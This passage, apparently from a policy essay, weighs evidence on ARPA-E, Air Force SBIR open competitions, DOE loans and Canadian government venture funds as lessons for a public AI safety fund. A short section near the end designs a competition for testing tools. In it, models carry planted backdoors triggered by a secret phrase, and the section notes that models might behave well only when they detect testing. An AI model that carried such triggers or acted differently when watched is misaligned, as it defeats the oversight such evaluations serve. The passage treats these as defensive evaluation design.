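| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | 1.9 (0.7–5.1) | 0.1 (0.01–0.9) | 1.8 (1.1–2.8) |
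| Odds of acquisition or listing | 0.7 (0.2–2.5) | 0.2 (0.05–1.1) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) |
| Odds of surviving to 2019 | 1.4 (0.4–4.8) | 0.3 (0.1–0.99) | 0.8 (0.1–10) |

ARPA-E's companies had a clear patent advantage, which was 50% even at the bottom of the range. Neither the rejected applicants nor EERE's companies had a patent advantage.

The venture capital result is much less clear. The coefficient is 0.643 with a standard error of 0.506, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.35 to 1.63. ARPA-E's companies may therefore have raised anywhere from 30% less than similar firms to 5.1 times as much. The paper's heading that they "were no more successful than similar firms" is stronger than this interval allows, although the text below it calls the result tentative.

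EERE's companies raised an estimated 1.8 times as much as other start-ups, slightly less than the 1.9 times for ARPA-E's. Only EERE's result is statistically significant, because its confidence interval is narrower, but a direct test found no detectable difference between the two. The results therefore don't establish that EERE helped its companies raise money and ARPA-E did not.

If the true multiple is 1.9 and the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of funded companies, ARPA-E would have needed about 55 companies for the confidence interval to just exclude 1, and about 110 for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. A public fund for AI safety would struggle to find 110 companies worth backing, so its evaluators will probably face intervals as wide as these. A statistically insignificant result would not by itself mean that the fund had failed.

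### Good choices or useful help

Rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as other cleantech firms, while funded companies raised about 1.9 times as much. The funded companies therefore raised roughly 18 times as much as the rejected ones, but this ratio is a poor guide to what an award does. It falls to about 4 in the full sample, and in both cases most of the gap comes from how little the rejected companies raised.

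The rejected companies may have done so badly for several reasons. ARPA-E may attract companies with risky, expensive plans that private investors dislike, in which case its money helped the winners catch up with ordinary start-ups. Goldstein and colleagues consider such a treatment effect consistent with their results. Or the programme directors may have seen that the rejected companies were weaker, which would be a selection effect. The list may also be unrepresentative, because applicants had to agree to publicise their technology, and a company that already had investors lined up had less reason to do so.

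Goldstein and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that selection explains everything. The rejected companies were good enough for ARPA-E to recommend them to others, the models adjust for earlier patents and funding, and ARPA-E says it prefers uncertain projects to safe ones. But they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of funding without random assignment. They describe their comparison as close in spirit to a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a scoring threshold. ARPA-E has no such threshold because its directors can override the scores, which lets them fund unusual ideas but makes it hard to find out whether the funding helped.

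A fund could keep most of that discretion and still learn more about the effect of its money. Its directors could choose their favourites outright, then pair the proposals they found hardest to separate and fund one from each pair by lottery. Comparing the winners and losers in even twenty such pairs would reveal more than studying a much larger group of handpicked companies.

If the patent result is entirely due to selection, ARPA-E's staff can recognise inventive companies, which is difficult even for venture capitalists. That would matter to a public investor, because the usual objection to picking winners is that officials can't do it. But even perfect selection adds nothing if the companies would have done the same work without the funding.

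Goldstein and colleagues reply that investors who back a company may still refuse to pay for a particular risky project inside it. In interviews with the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, investment firms said they generally avoid projects that depend on unproven technology, and one public company wanted a return of at least 20% a year. This argument is fair, and a well-funded AI laboratory might likewise not fund a tool that would help an outside inspector.

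### What patents leave out

Patents are easy to count, and a start-up can show them to investors. But part of the doubling could be extra filing rather than extra invention, because ARPA-E celebrates patents as one of its results and its directors may encourage companies to file them. Augustine complains in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, while some large companies avoid patents to keep their research secret. Goldstein and colleagues partly address this problem by weighting patents by how often later ones cite them, and ARPA-E's companies stay ahead on this measure.

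Augustine's ideal measure would be the tonnes of carbon ARPA-E kept out of the atmosphere, which he thought was probably impossible to calculate. The equivalent for AI would be the number of accidents a safety tool prevented, and nobody is likely to calculate that either. Patent counts would be an even worse substitute in AI safety than in energy, since much interpretability research appears as open papers and code.

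The business measures have problems too. David Danielson, one of ARPA-E's first programme directors and later an investor at Breakthrough Energy Ventures, told Physics Today that an acquisition usually means a start-up has failed and is selling its technology cheaply. He also found that the study had missed $230 million of venture capital for ARPA-E's companies, on top of the $984 million it recorded. Nobody did the same search for the comparison companies, whose records probably have gaps as well.

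Danielson also objected that the study left out companies that grew from university research, such as the battery company QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that she had counted only companies that existed when the awards were made, so that she could compare similar companies. Her rule makes the comparison fairer but excludes some of the agency's biggest successes, and a company that did not exist yet has no obvious control group.

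Danielson preferred to count companies worth over $1 billion. Three were together worth about $8.5 billion, against $3.3 billion of ARPA-E funding up to then, which he loosely described as a 19% annual return for taxpayers. However, taxpayers owned none of those shares, and his calculation credits ARPA-E with everything the companies achieved. *ARPA-E* (2017), from the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), had earlier reported that ARPA-E's companies raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. Similarly, in the 2020 study's raw figures, 52% of ARPA-E's companies raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of the others, but that gap is within the margin of error once the model accounts for what the companies were like beforehand.

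### The evidence since 2020

The National Academies published a second official evaluation in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that companies with awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than applicants without them. This supports the same finding in the 2020 study. However, a comparison with rejected applicants cannot show whether ARPA-E's companies did better than similar companies that never applied.

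The evaluation also looked for effects beyond the funded companies by measuring "field crowding", meaning whether later patents clustered around the technology that an award had supported. (This is almost the opposite of crowding out.) *ARPA-E*, by C3 Solutions, an advocacy group that favours the agency, reports that around 40% of awards showed significant crowding and just over half showed no significant change. Grist describes the 40% as cases in which ARPA-E's grants led other companies to join in. The grants may have had that effect, but a director who is good at spotting neglected fields will sometimes pick one that was about to become popular anyway.

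ARPA-E paid for the evaluation, as an act of Congress required, and two committee members had declared conflicts of interest. One advised an investor in companies with ARPA-E awards, and the other supervised laboratory staff who received ARPA-E money. The National Academies said it could find nobody else with equivalent experience and no conflict. An evaluation of an AI safety fund would run short of experts without conflicts sooner than the ARPA-E evaluation did.

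By C3 Solutions' count, ARPA-E has given $4.3 billion to more than 1,750 projects, and 293 of them, about a sixth, have attracted nearly $20 billion of private money. As with In-Q-Tel, nobody knows how much of that money would have been invested without ARPA-E. ARPA-E (2026) makes a stronger claim about nuclear fusion, where the agency has invested $134 million. The field had 12 companies when ARPA-E entered it and now has more than 50, with $10 billion of private investment. But ARPA-E counts only $1.5 billion of that as following its own awards.

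Many of these measures treat each project as separate, although people and ideas move between projects. *People, Places & Things* (2026), which uses ARPA-E's data to study how research programmes fit together, notes this limit and how hard it is to track commercial results over decades. None of the newer evidence overturns the 2020 finding or removes its uncertainty.

### SCALEUP and the far side of the valley

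Goldstein and colleagues concluded that ARPA-E had not fully solved the valley of death. Arunava Majumdar, the agency's first director, replied in Physics Today that it was never supposed to. In his view, ARPA-E's job was research, and others had to solve the problems that came afterwards.

In 2020 ARPA-E announced the first awards under SCALEUP, a programme that helps earlier grantees turn a working technology into something they can manufacture. Natron Energy received $19.9 million for sodium-ion batteries. Its chief executive, Colin Wessells, said the money would let Natron copy its first assembly line, as Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus* reported. He hoped to have a factory with up to 20 lines within about 18 months. In 2024 Natron announced a $1.4 billion plant in North Carolina, but it could not find the investors and shut down in 2025. Grist blames the change in American politics,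 which made investors less keen on electric vehicles. The SCALEUP award could help show that the batteries worked, but at about 1.4% of the plant's cost, it could not replace the missing investors.

Fervo Energy had a better outcome. It adapts oil and gas drilling methods to produce geothermal power, and it needed to know how water moved through cracks deep underground. ARPA-E gave it $1.18 million in 2019 to develop sensors for this and another $4.5 million in 2022, according to EFI Foundation's *Fervo and X-Energy* (2026). Fervo listed its shares in 2026, the first company of its kind to do so. C3 Solutions says Fervo developed much of its core drilling technology with private money. ARPA-E paid for only one missing part, which investors might well not have funded, and that is probably the most a grant of that size can do.

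The 2026 evaluation recommends raising SCALEUP's budget from about $40 million a year to $120 million. Lowry's summary justifies the increase on the grounds that few other funders support energy companies at that stage. This is evidence of a need for funding, but not that SCALEUP's companies do better than they would have without it. With Natron among the first two recipients, the program's effect should be checked before its budget is tripled.

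The evaluation also found that hiring had shifted towards older people and those from national laboratories, and that most programme directors had never worked at a start-up. Hiring matters because the agency depends on its directors' individual judgement. The good results for directors' choices come from 2009 to 2015 and may not apply to their successors.

### What carries over to AI

Many of the obstacles that held back ARPA-E's companies should be smaller for AI software companies. More than half of the start-ups in the 2020 study were manufacturers, and a battery company needs a factory before it can sell in quantity. A company that makes interpretability software can sell the same code to its second customer at little extra cost. Majumdar complained that energy could not compete for venture investors' attention because they could make six times their money from software in five years.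 Interpretability and compliance software would benefit from that preference, but secure hardware would not, as CHERI's slow progress suggests.

Speed is another difference. ARPA-E's own managers seem to think it takes too long to choose projects. In December 2026 the agency launched FASTER, a scheme to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research (Patel, 2026, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*). An AI safety fund would need to make quick funding decisions from the start.

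Cheaper development does not create customers, however. Majumdar said that anyone who creates something needs a place to sell it, and suggested a carbon tax, clean-energy standards or government purchases. Most of these are outside a research agency's power, just as their AI equivalents are outside an investment fund's. A safety tool could therefore get through technical development quickly and cheaply and still have no buyers.

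Fervo found buyers partly because companies such as Google needed electricity around the clock for their data centres, which mattered at least as much as the power being clean. An interpretability company could similarly sell its tool to laboratories that want to know why a training run went wrong. Those sales would keep the company in business, but its engineers would then work on what the laboratories pay for, which may be better models rather than safer ones.

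## US Air Force awards: whether the state should name the technology

A public funder could try to keep such a company working on safety by specifying exactly what it must build. The usual objection is that governments are bad at picking winners. Officials may know less than investors about which technology will work, and they don't lose their own money if they are wrong. Established companies know the officials and the paperwork, so they may keep winning awards without having the best ideas. Cancelling a project embarrasses whoever announced it, so governments can keep funding a failed project after private investors would have stopped.

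Private investors also choose badly, as they did in the cleantech boom, but they do not have to back one kind of technology. An AI safety fund exists to favour some technologies over others, so its managers can decide only how narrowly to choose.

### One bad loan and the rest of the portfolio

American critics of industrial policy often mention Solyndra. In 2009 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to this Californian company, whose solar panels needed no silicon, which was then expensive. The price of silicon collapsed, Chinese manufacturers sold ordinary panels for far less, and Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011. Officials had misjudged the market and were slow to give up. Earlier that year they had agreed that investors who lent the company another $75 million would be repaid before taxpayers.

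The loan programme as a whole did much better. In late 2014 the department reported losses of about $780 million, roughly 2% of the $34 billion it had committed, and Solyndra accounted for about two-thirds of them. By then the department had received $810 million in interest, but this was not a profit because the government had borrowed the money it lent. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office reported that the department expected its loans to eventually cost taxpayers about $2.2 billion, excluding administrative costs.

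One bankruptcy is therefore a poor guide to the programme, as one failed start-up would be to a venture fund. But a lender can absorb far fewer failures than a shareholder. If a loan earns 4% a year for five years, one total default cancels the interest on five good loans. When Tesla repaid its $465 million loan in 2013, nine years early, the government received its interest but no share of the company's later growth.

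A low loss rate can also mean officials were cautious. Much of the money went to solar and wind farms that already had long-term buyers for their electricity. Private lenders might have financed some of these farms anyway, and the number of defaults cannot show how many.

### From narrow topics to open calls

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme offers better evidence, because the Air Force ran competitions with narrow topics and open ones at the same time. Congress created SBIR in 1982. Federal agencies with large research budgets set aside part of them for small companies. The share was 3.2% in the late 2010s, and agencies spent $3.11 billion through the programme in 2018. The government takes no equity. A company first wins a small Phase 1 award to show that an idea is feasible, and can then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype.

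Air Force officials traditionally wrote the topics, and some were very narrow, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 the Air Force also held an open competition three times a year, in which a company could propose anything it thought the service might need. An open Phase 1 award was about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months under a traditional topic. The company used the time to look for someone in the Air Force who might buy its technology, and reported on whether the idea could work.

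Officials hoped to reach start-ups that had never sold to the military. Critics called some of the older participants "SBIR mills" because they relied on repeated small awards and rarely produced anything the armed forces used. The big defence contractors had also fallen behind similar companies. They were about 15% more innovative in 1976 but 15% to 40% less innovative by 2019, measured by citation-weighted patents, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

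### Comparing companies on either side of the cut-off

In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) used the Air Force's scoring system to measure the effect of winning an award. Evaluators score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals first, until the money runs out.

The budget sets the cut-off, so the team could use a regression discontinuity, which was impossible at ARPA-E. If there is money for five awards, and the fifth proposal scores 74 and the sixth 73, the two companies are probably much alike, but only the fifth gets an award.

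The method fails if someone can raise a favoured proposal above the cut-off. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Proposals did not bunch just above the cut-off, and companies on either side had similar histories. Evaluators' scores also varied a lot, and many losing proposals outscored a winning one on at least one criterion, so a single evaluator probably could not have fixed the result.

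The main sample contains 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The team followed them until January 2023. In simplified form, the model is:

Chance of success = a + b × award + c × award × open + adjustments

"Award" is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and "open" is 1 in an open competition and 0 in a conventional one. The effect of a conventional award is b, and that of an open award is b + c. For later military contracts, b was −8.6 percentage points and c was 20, so an open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points. The adjustments are for each proposal's score and rank and the competition it entered.

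| Outcome after the award | Open award | Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No detectable effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Weak evidence of a decrease |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | No detectable effect |
| Further SBIR awards | No detectable effect | Weak evidence of a large increase |

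These are large effects for $50,000. The increase in military contracts, for example, is about two-thirds of the average rate in the sample. Conventional awards had no measurable benefit, except perhaps helping companies win more of the same awards. This was also true before the open competitions began in 2018, so the lack of benefit was not simply due to the open competitions taking the best projects.

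The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The contract estimate has a wide confidence interval, and earlier versions of the study, which used a broader sample, found smaller effects. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2022) reported effects of 5.4 points for venture capital and 7.5 for contracts. The team could match awards to later contracts by company but not by product, so some of those contracts may be for other technologies.

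The Small Business Technology Council (SBTC, 2022), a trade association, complained that the research did not compare open awards with the successful traditional programme. Howell and colleagues did compare them, but only on outcomes they could count. In their 2022 summary, they accept that conventional awards may have benefits they did not observe, and say they cannot be sure that switching entirely to open awards would be best. In 2022 Congress told every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year, but did not require a complete switch.

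### Better calls or better applicants

Almost 10% of applicants to open competitions had raised venture capital before, compared with about 2% of applicants to conventional ones, and more of them worked in the San Francisco, Boston and New York areas. Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off is fair within each competition, but an award might do more for a start-up that investors are already watching. If so, the Air Force might have achieved similar results by keeping its narrow topics and advertising them in places like San Francisco.

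When Howell and colleagues tested this by adjusting for a company's age, size and field, the results hardly changed. They also examined 507 companies that had applied to the conventional programme and later to the open one. Among these companies, an open award raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11, although the effect on venture capital was not reliable. *Opening up Military Innovation*, a working paper by Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021), also covered two other reforms that attracted start-ups through faster contracts and outreach but kept specific topics. Awards under those reforms had smaller effects.

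Unmeasured differences could still account for about half the gap in contracts and venture capital between open and conventional awards, according to the team's worst-case calculation.

For a government that wants to steer, the most useful comparison is among the conventional topics, some of which were broader than others. The team measured breadth by converting the text of each proposal into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculating how widely the proposals on a topic varied. Awards on broader topics had a more positive effect on the number, originality and citations of patents than awards on narrow ones, which seem to have discouraged patenting. Officials can therefore choose a topic and still leave companies room to invent by defining it broadly.

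### Energy grants with official topics

Howell had earlier found large benefits in a programme whose officials chose the topics, the Department of Energy's SBIR grants. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied ranked applicants and found that an early award about doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% according to a draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). An early award also increased patents and revenue, and companies short of cash benefited most. The money seems to have helped because it paid for prototypes, and probably not because winning an award signalled a company's quality to investors.

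Howell and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the energy grants and the Air Force's conventional awards. The energy topics were much broader. One recent topic covered solar hardware and software in general, whereas the Air Force often named a particular device. The Department of Energy also gave more of its awards to newcomers, who accounted for the benefits in Howell's earlier study. In 2019 about half of its winners had won nothing in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Defense Department.

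The difference in breadth is the more convincing explanation. The main Air Force comparison left out previous winners, and conventional awards still brought no benefit, so the problem cannot just be that SBIR mills won too many of them. A first award may, however, turn a newcomer into a company that depends on awards. *Survive, But Not Thrive?* (Rathje, 2019) found that, in a matched sample of 27,730 start-ups, those with SBIR contracts from the Defense Department survived longer but grew more slowly. Unlike a company with a grant, one with a contract has to renegotiate if it wants to change its plans as it learns. Companies with modest ambitions may also be more likely to seek these contracts, which matching cannot rule out.

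Even a well-aimed grant affects other technologies. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* finds that for every patent produced by companies with energy grants, other inventors who benefited from the work produced three more, often in different technical areas. These extra inventions are welcome in energy policy, but in AI some of them could be new capabilities, which would reduce the differential gain even if the grant went to a safety tool.

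### Government as a customer

An open award may be valuable mainly because it makes a later sale more likely. A start-up can use the award to show investors that a very large customer is interested. Howell and colleagues distinguish this from a certification effect, because the company has to do some work to prove the military could use its product. The prospect of a Phase 2 award, worth about $830,000 on average, may also help.

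*The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (Cioaca, 2025) describes government research contracts as an implicit promise of later production contracts. Judging by stock-market reactions, a research contract is worth on average 19 times the revenue it could bring in directly. Most of this value goes to large companies that can manufacture what they develop, so a small AI safety company should not expect the same.

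Researchers have also studied whether government customers help venture-backed companies in general. In *Government Contracting and Venture Capital Exit Outcomes*, Suleymanov, Cumming and Javakhadze examined 69,371 investments made between 2004 and 2015 in American companies with no recent federal contracts. By early 2020, companies that had won a contract within three years of the investment were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have gone public and 4.9 points more likely to have been acquired. These estimates adjust for total funding, stage of development and the investors' reputation, among other factors.

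Better companies may win more contracts, so the three economists also used an instrumental variable, something that affects a company's chance of winning a contract but not the company's quality. Their instrument was the contracts won by other venture-backed companies in the same postal area, and using it raised the estimates to 4.7 and 12 points. But an area with many government contractors may also have more potential buyers and better investors, so location could affect exits directly. A company must also survive long enough to win a contract, which makes contracts look more helpful than they are.

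Companies with defence contracts were less likely to list on a stock exchange, while those with civilian contracts were more likely to. This fits Rathje's finding that companies survived but didn't grow much. A civilian agency may therefore be a better first customer for an AI safety company that hopes to expand.

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) compared 5,919 companies that won awards from across the department between 2012 and 2020 with 34,351 other research contractors. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, size, location and industry, winners were 9 percentage points more likely to raise private money and 23 points more likely to obtain a patent. The committee warns that the Defense Department may have chosen companies that were already stronger. The Air Force results make this explanation more plausible, because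 most of the period predates open competitions, and conventional awards had no such effects for companies near the cut-off.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, takes an approach between narrow and open topics. It describes a military problem and invites commercial companies to suggest solutions. About 6% of proposals have led to a prototype contract. The unit lists successful products in a catalogue that other parts of the armed forces buy from.

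*Defence innovation and procurement reform* (Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff, 2026) compares changes in military contracts between 115 companies in the catalogue and 456 other military suppliers, matched by location, industry and product. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any fixed differences between the companies. Listing raised a company's annual chance of winning a military contract by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the year of listing and the next. It had no detectable effect on patents, so the catalogue seems to help companies sell technology they already have.

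The estimated 447% rise in contract value is much less informative than it looks, because it combines companies whose contracts grew with companies that went from no contracts to some.

A company enters the catalogue only after its prototype has succeeded in a military trial, and such a company would probably win more contracts even without a catalogue. This weakens Kapstein and colleagues' claim that their evidence is causal, although the two groups did follow similar paths before listing. A comparison with companies whose prototypes narrowly failed would be more convincing, but Kapstein and colleagues had no data on prototypes that never reached the catalogue.

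### What the state gives up by steering

Anduril, which builds AI software and hardware for the military, won its first government contract through the Air Force's open competition in 2019. By 2023 it had at least $756 million in further military contracts. Howell and colleagues present Anduril as a success of the open competition, Kapstein and colleagues mention it as a success of the Defense Innovation Unit, and German's article on In-Q-Tel has Anduril's name in its title. Nobody knows how to divide the credit, or how much of this public support Anduril needed.

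Anduril is an excellent result for the Air Force, but a fund for safety-differentiated technology might count it as a loss because the company makes AI better at fighting.

Open competitions seem to work because companies choose what to develop, often something they are already pursuing for private customers. In the Air Force study, the benefits were larger for companies outside aerospace and defence. But private customers mostly want more capable AI, so a government that invited any useful AI idea would probably receive many proposals for better AI agents and few for ways to inspect them.

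Suppose an agency makes 50 awards in an open competition, and each raises the company's chance of success by 12 percentage points. If only 5 awards go to safety companies, the competition produces, on average, 0.6 additional safety successes and 5.4 others, some of which may increase risk. If all 50 awards went to safety companies in a narrow competition, each would need to raise the chance of success by only 1.2 points to produce the same 0.6 safety successes. A narrow competition can therefore help each company much less and still be the better choice, but the results for conventional Air Force awards don't show that it would raise the chance of success by even 1.2 points.

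### Naming the outcome and leaving the method open

A state could instead name the safety outcome it wants and let companies choose how to achieve it. DARPA's programme managers already work somewhat like this. The broader Air Force topics and the energy grants suggest the approach can work, although neither involved AI safety. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed six Defense Innovation Unit projects, officials cited broad problem statements as one reason for the successes.

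Tools for evaluating AI models would be a good subject for such a call. A narrow topic might ask for software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of deception. This would exclude a company that could detect deception better from the model's internal activity, and the software would be useless if developers stopped producing models with readable reasoning. A broader call could ask companies to help an outside tester find dangerous behaviour that the developer's own tests missed, using no more than 40 hours of staff time. With made-up figures, the agency might run it like this:

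1. It makes 40 awards of $50,000, each for three months. Every company must find an outside tester, such as a government institute or an auditor, who is willing to try its tool.
2. It chooses the eight most promising companies and gives each $800,000 to finish the tool.
3. It prepares 20 AI models and plants a hidden fault in ten of them. One might help with a forbidden task whenever the user includes a secret phrase, for example. The companies do not know which models have faults.
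4. Testers examine the models with each tool, and other testers of similar skill examine them without one. The agency counts the faults they find and their false alarms.
5. It buys licences for the two best tools at $1.5 million each.

The awards and licences cost $11.4 million. Suppose testers without a tool find four of the ten faults and raise one false alarm. With tool A, they find seven and also raise one false alarm. With tool B, they find nine but also flag eight of the ten healthy models. Tool A is better for most purposes because tool B flags almost everything. The agency does not need to care whether tool A examines the model's internal activity or asks it thousands of questions.

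The Air Force awards probably worked partly because winners could hope for much larger military contracts. An AI safety agency with no budget to buy what winners develop could offer them little beyond the $50,000 award.

Officials would still have to choose which faults to plant, and companies would design their tools to find those faults. A tool that is good at finding secret phrases may miss a model that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The agency could reduce this problem by changing the faults every year and asking outside researchers to devise some of them. Developers could use a good evaluation tool to fix a model and release it sooner, so the agency might require companies to sell their tools to independent testers as well as to developers.

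The agency would also struggle to tell whether its awards had made any difference, because 40 winners are too few, as ARPA-E's 25 were. Even if the share of winners that raised venture capital were 12 percentage points higher than the share among the 40 companies that came closest to winning, the same gap as in the Air Force study, the difference could easily be due to chance. The agency would need to combine results from several calls for proposals, which it can do only if it scores every proposal and keeps records of the companies it rejects.

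## Government venture funds in Canada and other countries: crowding out private capital

An agency that gives small awards to 40 companies hardly affects what other investors do. Crowding out should have been most likely in Canada, because its governments worked on a much larger scale. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2010), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, estimate that funds which Canadian governments owned or subsidised supplied over half of the venture capital invested in the country's companies. Comparable American programmes supplied about 5%.

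### How a tax credit can outbid a private fund

The most important of these programmes was the labour-sponsored fund, which began in Quebec in the early 1980s and spread to most other provinces a decade later. A trade union had to sponsor each fund and appoint most of its board, although professional managers usually ran it. Only individuals could invest. They received a tax credit of 15% from the federal government and typically another 15% from their province, so $1,000 of shares cost them $700.

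That credit let the fund pay more for the same company. Suppose a private fund expects a stake in a start-up to be worth $1.5 million eventually, and its investors want a return of 50% over that time. It can pay at most $1 million. A labour fund can pay $1.43 million, because the government gives its investors $430,000 of that back, so they spend $1 million of their own money and would also make 50%.

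The founders prefer the higher offer, so the private fund must drop out or pay more and earn less. Pension funds then become less willing to finance its managers again. A labour fund raises prices even on deals it bids for and loses, so one subsidised dollar can drive out more than one private dollar.

Other rules made the funds less efficient. Cumming and MacIntosh (2003), in *Comparative Venture Capital Governance*, explain that funds were penalised unless they put 50% to 80% of new money into eligible companies within a year or two, which could force managers into unsuitable deals. Yet by the end of 1996, Canada's uninvested venture capital equalled three years of investment, and the second-largest labour fund had invested only 19% of its money and had stopped raising more.

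Cumming and MacIntosh's *Crowding out private equity* (2006), which used data from 1977 to 2001, concluded that labour funds had displaced so much private money that Canada's total pool of venture capital shrank. In a later report for the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, they estimated the loss at over 400 investments a year, worth almost $1 billion, according to the trade paper Investment Executive. The tax credits cost about $300 million a year. *A Drop in an Empty Pond* (Cumming, Johan and MacIntosh, 2016) found similar crowding out with data up to 2011.

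The estimate adjusts for the stock market, interest rates and economic growth, but it depends on what private investors would have done without the labour funds. Governments may have favoured these funds most when private investors were already losing interest, which would make the funds look more harmful than they were. The claim that the total pool shrank is therefore less certain than the claim that some crowding out occurred.

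The funds' trade association replied that labour funds had earned better returns than institutional venture funds over the previous ten years. Even if this is true, the institutional funds might have earned more if they had not had to bid against subsidised money.

### Weaker companies or weaker help

Brander, Egan and Hellmann studied the companies rather than the funds. They searched current and archived websites for every Canadian company that had venture backing between 1996 and 2004, and found 3,720, more than twice as many as the usual commercial database contained.

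| | Private investors only | Government-sponsored only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,208 | 1,784 | 728 |
| Acquired or listed | 12.3% | 7.3% | 17.7% |
| Survived to 2006, including exits | 41.1% | 36.8% | 49.3% |
| At least one Canadian patent | 13.7% | 11.7% | 32.4% |
| Also raised American venture capital | 10.0% | 6.7% | 31.0% |

When the team adjusted for the number of investors, companies with both government and private investors were no more likely to exit than those with only private backing. Companies with both look the best before that adjustment, but a promising company raises more rounds from more investors and so is more likely to end up with at least one of each.

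Even after adjustment for industry, year and number of investors, companies with only government-sponsored investors were less likely to exit than privately backed companies. They also had about a third fewer Canadian patents, although there was no reliable difference in American patents.

These results would not necessarily mean that the programmes had failed. A good public fund should back companies that benefit other people but that private investors narrowly reject, and such companies will probably do somewhat worse commercially. If this selection effect explained the weaker results, they could even be a good sign, because the fund would be financing additional companies rather than competing with private investors for the same ones. A treatment effect, in which the funds themselves made companies do worse, would be a real problem, and might mean that the funds' managers gave poorer advice.

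To separate the effect of government funding from differences in company quality, Brander and colleagues used provincial politics as an instrumental variable. Provinces with left-leaning governments had more government-sponsored investment, for reasons unrelated to the quality of any particular company. With this instrument, the estimated disadvantage of government-sponsored funding was larger. The researchers took this as suggestive evidence that nearly all of the disadvantage was a treatment effect and that the funds were competing for companies private investors would have backed anyway.

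I would not put much weight on that step, and the three economists themselves call it far from definitive.

The instrument is valid only if a left-leaning government affects companies solely through venture funds, but such a government may also change taxes, labour law or grants. The model also does not adjust for lasting differences between provinces. The estimated effect on exits became more than five times as large, and poor advice seems unlikely to explain an effect of that size.

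The same data give a rougher but more believable measure of crowding out. After adjustment for year and industry, a company first funded under a left-leaning government had 0.59 more government-sponsored investors and 0.30 fewer private ones. Every two extra government-sponsored investors replaced about one private investor. The total number of investors clearly rose in high-technology industries, but not reliably in others. The data include the number of investors but not how much each one invested, so the loss in dollars could be larger or smaller.

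### A small public share and a large one

Canada is one country with an unusual tax credit. Brander, Du and Hellmann (2010), in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, examined 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. About 9% had received some of it from government-sponsored funds. The working paper asks how a company's chance of a successful exit varied with the public share of its venture money. In simplified form, the model that fitted best was:

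Exit score = 3.56s − 11.5s² + 8.01s³ + adjustments

Here s is the public share, from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a better chance of exit. The public contribution to the score peaks when s is about 0.19, falls back to zero at 0.45 and is lowest at about 0.76. For a company with a 15% chance of exit with only private money, that chance would be about 24% at the peak and 7% at the lowest point.

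The exact curve depends on fairly few companies, so the team also sorted the companies into groups. The last column below converts the published coefficients into probabilities for the same hypothetical company.

| Public share of venture money | Companies | Chance of exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,934 | 15% |
| Less than half | 922 | 21% |
| Half or more, but not all | 450 | 12% |
| All | 546 | 17%, not reliably different from 15% |

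The last row shows that companies with no private investor did about as well as privately funded ones. If state control harmed companies, they should have done worst, so this result is evidence against that conclusion.

Of the publicly backed companies, 81% had some public money in their first round, and a small public share in that round was still associated with better exits. This makes it less likely that the association arose only because successful companies attracted a little public money later. In the first-round comparison, the disadvantage of a large public share became too uncertain to rely on.

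The team then used the availability of public venture money in each country and year as an instrumental variable. The pattern held, but the estimates are too large to take literally. They imply that a minority public share would raise a 15% chance of exit to about 59%, and that a majority share would reduce it almost to zero.

Majority public funding was associated with worse exits mainly in "hot" markets, meaning years when a country's companies raised more venture capital than usual. Brander and colleagues infer that government-sponsored funds invest badly without private partners when private money is abundant. Another explanation is that a company that still has to get most of its funding from the state in such years may be one that other investors have turned down.

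Finally, the benefit of a minority share appeared only for funds that governments supported, for example through tax credits or matching money, and not for funds they owned. This doesn't give a simple rule for designing a fund, because the "supported" group includes Canada's labour funds and the "owned" group includes In-Q-Tel, an independent non-profit that takes very small stakes. In the OECD working paper *Understanding Government Venture Capital*, Berger, Criscuolo and Dechezleprêtre (2025) argue that ownership is a poor measure of government involvement. It is more informative to ask who chooses the companies, who sits on the board and who bears the losses.

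### What changed by 2015

The journal version, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), has a different emphasis, and its abstract begins with how much money companies raised. Companies with both public and private investors raised more than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only public ones. Markets with more public venture funding also had more venture-backed companies and more venture capital per company, so public money seemed largely to add to private money.

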